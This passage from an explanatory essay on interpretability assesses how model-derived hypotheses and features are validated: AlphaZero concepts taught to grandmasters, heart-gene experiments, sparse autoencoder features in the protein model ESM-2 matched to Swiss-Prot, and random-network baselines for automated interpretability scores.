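Some of the hypotheses matched earlier neuroscience, such as those linking body parts to the extrastriate body area and scenes to the parahippocampal place area. The method also produced hypotheses about small, recently identified regions of the prefrontal cortex, where there was less earlier work to compare them with.

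Sanchez and Yu report that the experiments' success rate varied and was lower overall than the 80% for iterative random forests. This comparison should not count for much, because the 80% comes from five laboratory tests, whose targets experts helped choose, and 20 comparisons with old results. A method that tests every hypothesis in an experiment has many more chances to fail, and its lower rate may be more informative.

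The hypothesis may not describe what the brain model has learned, because the language model that writes the summary in step 2 may oversimplify the phrases or invent a theme. If the story fails to activate the region, either the brain model or the summary could be wrong. A story that does activate the region shows that the region probably responds to that theme, but the summary could still describe the brain model poorly. This is why Sanchez and Yu grade the method only "partial" on the first tier, despite giving it the top grade on the fifth.

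### From silenced cells back to the model

The heart study has a similar gap between the model's result and what the experiment tested. In the forest, certain variants near CCDC141 and IGF1R, in combination, help to predict the mass of the left ventricle. The experiment showed that silencing the genes themselves changes the size of cells in a dish. Natural variants usually have much subtler effects than silencing, and a heart can become heavier for reasons other than larger cells.

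The variants may not act through the gene they are named after. Wang and colleagues found that only 14% of the variants in or closely tied to the CCDC141 region affect how active CCDC141 is, while 22% affect how cells process the RNA of another gene, FKBP7. CCDC141 could therefore influence the size of heart cells, as the experiment indicates, while some of the variants in the model act through FKBP7. The experiment would then have confirmed a real effect of CCDC141, but not quite the biological relationship the model relied on.

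The prediction was also rather vague. The forest records whether the presence or absence of a variant matters in each interaction, but the team did not use this information when choosing what to test, so the main prediction was only that two genes would interact somehow. Any departure from additivity could support it. For example, in the team's measurements of how far each cell's outline departs from a circle, CCDC141 and TTN reinforced each other in diseased cells and counteracted each other in healthy ones, and Wang and colleagues report both as epistasis. A prediction of the direction and rough size of each effect would have been much easier to refute.

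The experiment also does not explain how the genes interact. In her dissertation, Tang suggests that they share transcription factors. The overlap was greater than expected by chance for CCDC141 and TTN, but not for CCDC141 and IGF1R. The only overlap she reports for the second pair was in a category of genes related to nerve cell projections, which has no obvious connection with heart muscle.

Even so, the interactions aren't doubtful in the way the asthma explanation is. The researchers chose which cells to treat, so differences in inheritance or medical care can't explain the results. There is good evidence that CCDC141 and IGF1R jointly affect cell size, at least in healthy cells, and nobody would have thought to test that pair without some reason to single it out.

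The forest as a whole is still far from being an explained model. It uses up to 1,405 variants in 500 trees, and the experiments tested only three genes and two of their interactions. An expert who accepted all five results would have no particular reason to trust the rest of the model. She would also have to accept its accuracy, but its predictions are wrong 45% of the time. No doctor would rely on them, and the team never intended doctors to. Tang describes such models as a source of hypotheses, and says researchers usually need several rounds of experiments and many kinds of validation before they can confidently claim a discovery.

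## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

When a model may contain knowledge that experts lack, researchers can't test its ideas only against what experts already believe, because that would rule out anything new. Researchers in the heart study got around this problem by changing genes in cells. In chess, researchers can teach the model's ideas to strong players and see whether the players choose better moves.

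AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its neural network, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) looked for concepts that humans lack and taught some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

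Strong chess programs may use concepts unfamiliar to human players. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* describes another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy falls to 50–65%. The deeper layers may use other concepts, or they may encode the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

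### Finding a concept without a name for it

AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and assume that the network represents it as a list of weights, v. Multiplying the network's internal numbers z by these weights and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position. They found the weights without any human labels:

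1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. (With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker.) The difference between them is something that AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is probably difficult.
2. For each position, take the continuation that AlphaZero chose and several that it considered but rejected.
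3. Find the smallest weights that score the chosen continuation at least as high as the rejected ones at every step t: minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ.
4. Collect other positions where the same weights also favour AlphaZero's choice. These are the concept's prototypes, and they serve as puzzles.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Minimising it sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequality as written, so a useful solution needs a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the network had only two internal numbers, which were (2, 5) and then (4, 3) in the chosen continuation, and (1, 6) and then (1, 2) in the rejected one. A weight on the first number works because that number is higher in the chosen continuation at both steps. A weight on the second fails at the first step, because 5 is less than 6.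 For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

### Filters for usefulness and novelty

Most lists of weights found in this way are useless, so Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn from them. The student was an earlier training version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

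As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's prototypes than students trained on the concept, and also less on random positions. The second result is a little awkward because it suggests that part of what a student learns from studying a concept is more general than the concept.

The next filter compared each concept with human play. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in which the internal numbers vary in each collection. They then tried to reconstruct the concept from the first k directions of each:

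novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions.

The error is the squared distance between v and the closest weighted sum of the k directions. A concept passed if its novelty was positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

That is a lenient test of novelty. The concepts came from AlphaZero's games, so one would expect AlphaZero's directions to fit them better. The filter also measures what grandmasters play, not all that they know, so an idea they understand but rarely get to use could pass as new.

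Better evidence that AlphaZero can add to human chess knowledge comes from how the network represents positions from its own games and from human games. In a late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the two sets were about equally varied at the input (728 and 730).

### Four world champions and 13 concepts

Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

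1. The player solved 12 or 16 puzzles without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated.
3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and did not tell the players which concept each puzzle illustrated. They counted a puzzle as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

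| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

All four improved. Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%), though nearly half of the extra solutions came from the first player. (The fourth player's reported gain fits a total of 16 puzzles in the last phase better than 15.)

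The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". They also found the puzzles very complicated. Even after seeing AlphaZero's solution, one player called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

Players did better on eight of the 13 concepts after the lesson, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but that figure looks too small. Given this split and average gain, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the gain would still be more than twice the standard error. A cruder calculation is less favourable. If scores on each of the ten concepts that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to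 two would happen about 11% of the time.

Even if the improvement is real, the lesson on the concepts may not have caused it. The players had more practice by the third phase, and four puzzles per concept are too few to guarantee that the two sets were equally hard. Schut and colleagues also note that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but argue that world champions look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but the first player solved none of the 12 puzzles before seeing the kind of move AlphaZero chooses.

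A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as the control students did in the network experiment. Recruiting more world champions would be hard, but since each player had different concepts, the researchers could also have tested each one on a few puzzles from another player's set. If a player improved just as much on concepts she hadn't studied, the gain would be due to practice or priming. Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

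### Michie's criteria

The idea of judging a machine's hypothesis by teaching it to people is much older than AlphaZero. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which Kovalerchuk and colleagues summarise:

- Weak: the machine's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: it also states its hypotheses in symbolic form, for instance as rules.
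- Ultra-strong: it also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied the data alone.

Muggleton and colleagues (2018) made the last criterion measurable. They defined a rule's comprehensibility to a group of people as the mean accuracy with which those people, after studying the rule briefly, can use it from memory to classify new material.

In their own experiment, students saw facts about a fictional chemistry whose hidden rule was the grandparent-grandchild relation in disguise. The researchers asked 22 of them to work out the rule from examples. Only 13 attempted an answer, and only one got it right. The other 21 students then answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions correctly (25%). After reading the rules that a learning program found in the same examples, they averaged 5.24 (75%). A second group, who saw the rules without trying to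 find them first, scored 62%, so practice can't explain most of the gain.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning and argues that such learning should be a central goal for AI systems that do science.

The chess study does not meet Michie's criterion as he stated it. Nobody has put AlphaZero's concepts into symbolic form, and the grandmasters' lesson was close to studying data alone, since it consisted of positions with AlphaZero's moves. AlphaZero's network contributed mainly by determining which positions belonged together. A control group given random positions would have shown whether that grouping helped.

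### When a correct explanation makes people play worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) used a control group in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. They taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. For example, to win in two, a player should make a move that creates two threats while leaving the opponent with none.

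The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online. All of them practised on positions and saw which moves were right, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on the program's rules. The explanations made no clear difference in positions one move from a win, improved play at two moves (p = 0.028), and made it worse at three (p = 0.005).

The rule for three moves is correct, but it is much longer than the others. Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if people can hold it in mind and applying it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Michie had a similar idea and called the range of programs that suit human understanding the "human window".

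When teaching fails, the explanation may be true but too hard to use. This could be why the teaching went badly for two of AlphaZero's concepts, although chance would also explain it. The quality of the teaching matters too. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning.

### Playing the move and knowing why it works

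Successful teaching doesn't show that a grandmaster understands the concept either. The grandmaster might learn to recognise a type of position and the sort of move AlphaZero makes there, without knowing why the move is good. The student networks presumably learned in a similar way.

Ai and colleagues found signs of such a gap when they asked participants to describe the strategy behind some of their moves. In positions three moves from a win, participants had chosen the right move in 49 of 86 cases, but none of the 86 descriptions was of high quality. A high-quality description had to include every element of the program's rule in the right order, or explain correctly why the move worked. Some players may have had good reasons that didn't match the rule, and others may have guessed. Students who had seen the program's explanations also gave nine good descriptions in positions two moves from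 a win, but two of these were for wrong moves.

One could reply that explaining a chess idea just means being able to use it and trace its consequences. A move is good only because of what can follow from it under the rules, so a player who knows how to continue after every reasonable reply has nothing more to learn about why it is good. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) gives a version of Michie's ultra-strong criterion that fits this view, since it requires the user to understand the hypotheses "and their consequences".

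In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. Here it leaves White better because the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

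This reply is convincing for chess, but it requires more than the study measured, because a player could choose the bishop move without having seen the queen sacrifice. A stricter test would use pairs of similar positions that differ in a detail like the h6 pawn, so that the idea works in only one of them. Someone who had learned only the pattern would play it in both. As another improvement, Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds.

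The players' comments provide some evidence of real understanding. One grandmaster explained a quiet queen move by saying "it stops Ne4 and protects f4", and followed AlphaZero's plan as far as a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. These are chess reasons that other experts can check.

However, these reasons explain only a single move. The queen move and the bishop move are supposed to illustrate the same concept, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear how. They suggest that the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses while improving one's own pieces, but that description also fits much other strong play. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. In Kovalerchuk and colleagues' terms, some of AlphaZero's moves come close to being explained, because experts can check them by calculation.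 The concept is barely explainable, since a player can sometimes apply it but nobody can say what it is.

The argument from consequences also depends on chess having rules that everyone knows. A doctor can trace how asthma changes each patient's predicted risk in the pneumonia model and still not know whether asthma protects anyone. Even in chess, a player who learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would appear to have improved, because the test measures agreement with AlphaZero. Such mistakes are probably rare, and a different chess program could check for them.

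## Protein model features compared with biological databases

A chess player can check one of AlphaZero's moves by calculating what follows from it. Biologists can rarely calculate what a stretch of protein does, so they find out by experiment and record the results in databases. Researchers who claim to have found biological concepts inside a network can look those concepts up in the databases.

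A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in about 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape, and the protein's function in the cell depends on that shape. A protein language model treats the amino acids as words. The widely used model ESM-2 was trained to predict hidden amino acids in natural sequences, with about 15% hidden at a time. Its training data didn't include proteins' shapes or functions, yet other programs can predict a protein's shape from ESM-2's internal numbers, so the model has evidently learned some biology.

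### A second network that looks for features

The smallest version of ESM-2 has six layers, and each layer represents every amino acid with 320 numbers, one per neuron. A single neuron may be active for several unrelated reasons. Many researchers think networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

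A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It takes the activity x of one layer, rewrites it as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f(x) = max(0, Wx + c)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is the pattern of neuron activity that the feature stands for. Training adjusts W, b, c and the patterns to minimise

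loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises a lot of feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. In an invented example with b = 0 and λ = 0.1, two neurons have the activity (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Features used | Reconstruction | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
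| 3 of the first and 4 of the second | (3, 4) | 7 | 0.7 |
| 5 of the third | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.5 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has the lower loss, so training favours a single feature over a mixture of two. If the third pattern occurs wherever a protein binds zinc, a biologist will find that feature easier to name than either neuron. The loss has no term for biological meaning, so someone still has to check whether the features mean anything to a biologist.

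### Matching features with Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, made this check with Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt protein database that curators have reviewed. (The study later appeared in Nature Methods, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026).) They trained autoencoders with 10,240 features on each layer of the small ESM-2, and took 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites, zinc fingers and signal peptides. They then did the following:

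1. Split 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins into two halves, one for finding matches and one for confirming them.
2. Count a feature as "on" at an amino acid if its strength passes a threshold, and try five thresholds.
3. Calculate precision, the share of "on" amino acids that have the annotation, and recall, the share of annotated regions in which the feature is on at least once.
4. Combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and accept the match if F1 is above 0.5 in both halves.

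The unusual definition of recall, which counts regions instead of amino acids, can greatly change a feature's score. One feature was on at just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It had no false positives, but by the ordinary definition its recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Counted by region, its recall and F1 are both 1. This seems fair, since the feature found every domain, but it also makes the test lenient. A feature that is on at least once in every annotated region will pass if slightly more than a third of the amino acids it marks have the annotation.

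These are the highest counts for any layer:

| | Matched features or neurons | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 of 10,240 | 143 |
| Single neurons | 46 of 320 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features from a model with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

There were 32 times as many features as neurons, so the counts of 2,548 and 46 exaggerate the difference. About 25% of the features matched a concept, compared with 14% of the neurons. The comparison also disadvantaged the neurons, because only the top of a neuron's range counted as "on", so a neuron that signals a concept with a strongly negative value could not match it. The number of concepts matched is better evidence that the autoencoder found something the neurons don't show separately. A later version of *InterPLM* reports that a model with 650 million parameters yielded substantially more concepts than the one with 8 million.

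### False alarms that turned out to be missing labels

When a feature activates where Swiss-Prot has no annotation, it counts as a mistake, but the database may be missing the annotation. One feature activated on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the remaining protein in InterPro, another database. Another feature suggested that Swiss-Prot was missing a label for peptidase S1, a domain of protein-cutting enzymes, and InterPro had that label. A third suggested binding sites in enzymes that attach sugars, but nobody had confirmed these sites.

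InterPro could have contradicted these predictions, so the first two cases are small but real tests. Simon and Zou write that such false positives "often indicate missing annotations", but they describe only a few examples and don't say how many false positives they looked at. Reviewers of the preprint on PREreview asked why nobody had already annotated the Nudix protein. Biologists usually fill such gaps with BLAST, a program that finds similar sequences whose labels they can copy. The reviewers thought BLAST would probably have worked here. If so, the feature was right but told biologists little they couldn't have learned more easily.

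### What a database match leaves open

Simon and Zou compared about 22 million combinations per layer (10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds), so some will match well by chance. Most of their matches are unlikely to be due to chance, given the results from the second half of the proteins and the shuffled model. However, they split the proteins at random, so close relatives could land in both halves, and a feature that recognises one family would then match in both. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026), a study of the same model, partly avoided this problem by grouping similar sequences and taking at most one from each group.

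Setlur and colleagues tried to predict where each feature is active from the protein's local shape (bends, twists and nearby contacts) and some information about its amino acids. In the fourth layer, 93% of the features were related to these descriptors more than chance would explain. But for 82% of those features, the predictions scored below 0.3, where guessing scores about 0.01 and a perfect prediction scores 1. A statistically significant match can therefore be too weak to describe the feature.

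A feature can strongly match a label and still be misnamed. Simon and Zou found three features that matched the beta barrels (barrel-shaped structures) of one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. All three passed the test and received the same label, but only the first was specific to that family. The other two responded to beta barrels in general. A label can also be too broad, as when Setlur and colleagues describe four features that share one InterPro label, although each is active in a different part of the domain.

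Other features may represent something that no curator has recorded. Simon and Zou report that Swiss-Prot concepts cover less than 20% of features across the layers. Databases grow slowly, and a standard collection of short motifs held only about 350 as of 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. A feature without a match might be a discovery or noise, and comparing it with the database can't show which.

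Researchers increasingly ask a language model to describe such features. Claude's descriptions of 1,200 InterPLM features predicted fairly well how strongly new proteins would activate them (median correlation 0.72). For a larger protein model, GPT-5 wrote biological descriptions of all 16,384 features. Because it described every feature, this result doesn't show whether GPT-5 would reject a feature that has no biological meaning. It would be useful to know what it writes about features from a shuffled model.

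### Changing the features inside the model

A feature can match a database perfectly and still have no influence on the model's predictions. Simon and Zou tested whether features influence predictions in one simple case. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features were active on such repeats. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden position three places later, then turned these features up at the visible glycine only. The model assigned a higher probability to glycine at the hidden position. Features that respond to glycine in general are a good control, and they had no such effect at a distance. Simon and Zou acknowledge that they tried only a few, rather similar sequences.

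Setlur and colleagues went further by removing 200 features, one at a time, across 947 proteins and measuring the effect on ESM-2's contact map, which predicts which amino acids end up close together. For a significant proportion of the features, removal changed the associated geometric property of the map more than removing control features that were active about as often. They call this a preliminary experiment. In their main example, the effect grew steadily with the amount removed, but they describe contacts as becoming less likely in the text and more likely in a caption. In *Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Interpret Protein Structure Prediction*, Yang, Yang and Parsan applied autoencoders to the much larger language model behind ESMFold, which predicts whole structures, and changed features in case studies.

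*RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that folds proteins and reasons about their functions. When the developers replaced the model's internal memory of a protein with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the F1 score of its answers barely changed, falling from 0.781 to 0.774. Together, the autoencoder's features therefore carry nearly everything the answers depend on. But only 13.7% of the features had a database label (against 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder), and the answers might depend mainly on the unlabeled ones.

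These experiments show what a feature does in the model. To test how features relate to real proteins, *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared them with laboratory measurements of how well mutated proteins work. Proteins tended to lose more function when a mutation silenced a biologically labelled feature at more positions. The researchers had not trained on these measurements, so the test could have failed. The result is still a correlation, and a feature that only tracked how little a position varies between species might produce the same one.

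Work on image models gives a reason not to substitute matching for such experiments. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features of image models with human labels such as "striped belly", then changed a single attribute in pictures and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. For one common type of autoencoder trained on bird pictures, adding features improved the matching up to a point, while the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Even untrained autoencoders matched more labels when they had more features, because each label had more candidate features.

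### Autoencoders trained on random networks

General language models have no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, so researchers usually score a model's features with a second language model. The second model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. It then uses the description to judge which words are correctly marked in new passages. If its judgments are accurate, researchers count the feature as interpretable.

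In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this score to networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers before training the autoencoders. At the largest size, scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model. A control in which each word was represented by new random noise every time it appeared scored close to chance.

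Part of the explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern of activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks were mostly active on one or a few words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

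Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing real, and that conclusion would be wrong. They also mention a possible defence of the method, which is that a random network does perform a simple computation, passing on the structure of its input, and the autoencoder may describe it faithfully. This defence seems right, but it means that a high score is not evidence that the network has learned anything. The scores did separate trained from random networks in an earlier study of one-layer models, and in Heap and colleagues' own results the gap between the two was larger for small models.

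The shuffled protein model suggests that annotations from outside the model are a better test of whether features were learned. It produced hundreds of features that matched individual types of amino acid, the protein equivalent of single words, but none that matched Swiss-Prot's biological concepts. The annotations separated learned features from unlearned ones because curators had recorded properties that can't be identified from a single amino acid. Klotz and colleagues likewise found that matching features with human labels distinguished untrained autoencoders from trained ones, while some popular scores did not. However, their baseline was less demanding because they left the autoencoder untrained but kept the trained image model.

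### Words a urologist recognises and a circuit she doesn't

Hsu and colleagues (2024 and 2025) looked for the parts of a network that produce its answer. They studied a version of the language model BERT that read pathology reports on prostate cancer and assigned the primary Gleason score, a standard grade based on how abnormal the tissue looks. According to Sanchez and Yu, the method first identifies a circuit, a small set of attention heads (the components that compute attention weights) that together account for the model's output. It then averages the attention of these heads and highlights the words that receive the most.

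Urologists who reviewed the highlighted words found criteria that matter for the grade, and the highlights helped them tell better models from worse ones. Sanchez and Yu still see a "semantic gap", because the circuit describes how information flows through the network, while the urologists were judging a diagnostic rationale. "These heads pass information to those heads" is a quasi-explanation, and no urologist can say whether it is medically sound. The urologists therefore approved only the highlighted words, not the circuit. Sanchez and Yu want clear evidence that clinicians can translate consistently between the circuit and a diagnostic rationale, and the lack of it is one reason the method gets only partial marks on the lower TRUST tiers.

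The highlighted words are also weak evidence by themselves, because a model that correctly grades tumours from reports almost certainly has to use the sentences about the tumour. One useful control would be to show urologists the words highlighted by randomly chosen heads. Another would be to edit a phrase about the tissue, have a urologist predict the new grade, and check whether the heads in the circuit account for the change in the model's answer.

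A biologist can immediately understand a protein feature labeled "Nudix box" and test it against what she knows, but apart from cases like the glycine repeats, there is little evidence about what each feature contributes to the model's predictions. The circuit, by contrast, contributes to the answer, but there is no clinical name for what it does.

### Claims that can fail, repeat and predict

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, demand three things of claims about a network's internals. A claim should be falsifiable, so that a targeted experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, which means that the same mechanism turns up in new runs and on different data. And it should be predictive, so that it says in advance how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. They rate four families of methods:

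| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts chosen by experts | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

Some evidence supports the low mark for autoencoders on reproducibility. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. They also cite work showing that the features an autoencoder finds depend on how it was trained.

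Their main example shows why a claim needs testing on unfamiliar data. Suppose that in a translation model's training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one of the model's neurons is active whenever it chooses the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish. The neuron might represent doctors or men, and every training sentence fits both readings. The neuron would show that the model infers gender from profession only if it represents doctors. Testing the model on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor would help show which reading is right. The receptor label on the general beta-barrel features is the same kind of mistake, and somebody noticed it only after looking at other proteins.

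Rating whole families of methods is rather coarse, since the same autoencoder can support both testable and untestable claims. "Turning up this feature will make glycine more likely three positions later" is a falsifiable prediction, and other researchers can repeat the experiment. "This feature represents collagen" is much harder to refute unless its author says what would count against it.

Biology supplies many of the tests for a protein model, but it is less clear what could replace it for a general language model. One candidate is knowledge about the text itself, because a linguist can check whether a supposed past-tense feature is active on past-tense verbs. This is close to what Simon and Zou did with Swiss-Prot, and it has the same limitation, since it tests what the feature responds to and not how the model uses it. In practice, another language model often judges the features. How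 that model works is not fully understood either, and Heap and colleagues have shown that it easily accepts features from a random network.

Researchers can also test their methods on cases with a known answer. Simon and Zou mention chess and Othello, where the exact state of the board is known. A method that fails on these games deserves little trust elsewhere, but one that succeeds may not work on a model that writes essays.

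The remaining option is to experiment on the network, which is far easier than experimenting on hearts or proteins. Researchers can change any number inside it, rerun it as often as they like and compare the result with a random baseline. This can show that a component has a certain effect, much as early chemists could show that two substances react before they had a theory of atoms. But without an accepted theory of which effects to expect, an expert has little basis for calling a surprising result implausible. A claim about a general language model can therefore be well tested without the model being "explained" as Kovalerchuk and colleagues define it.
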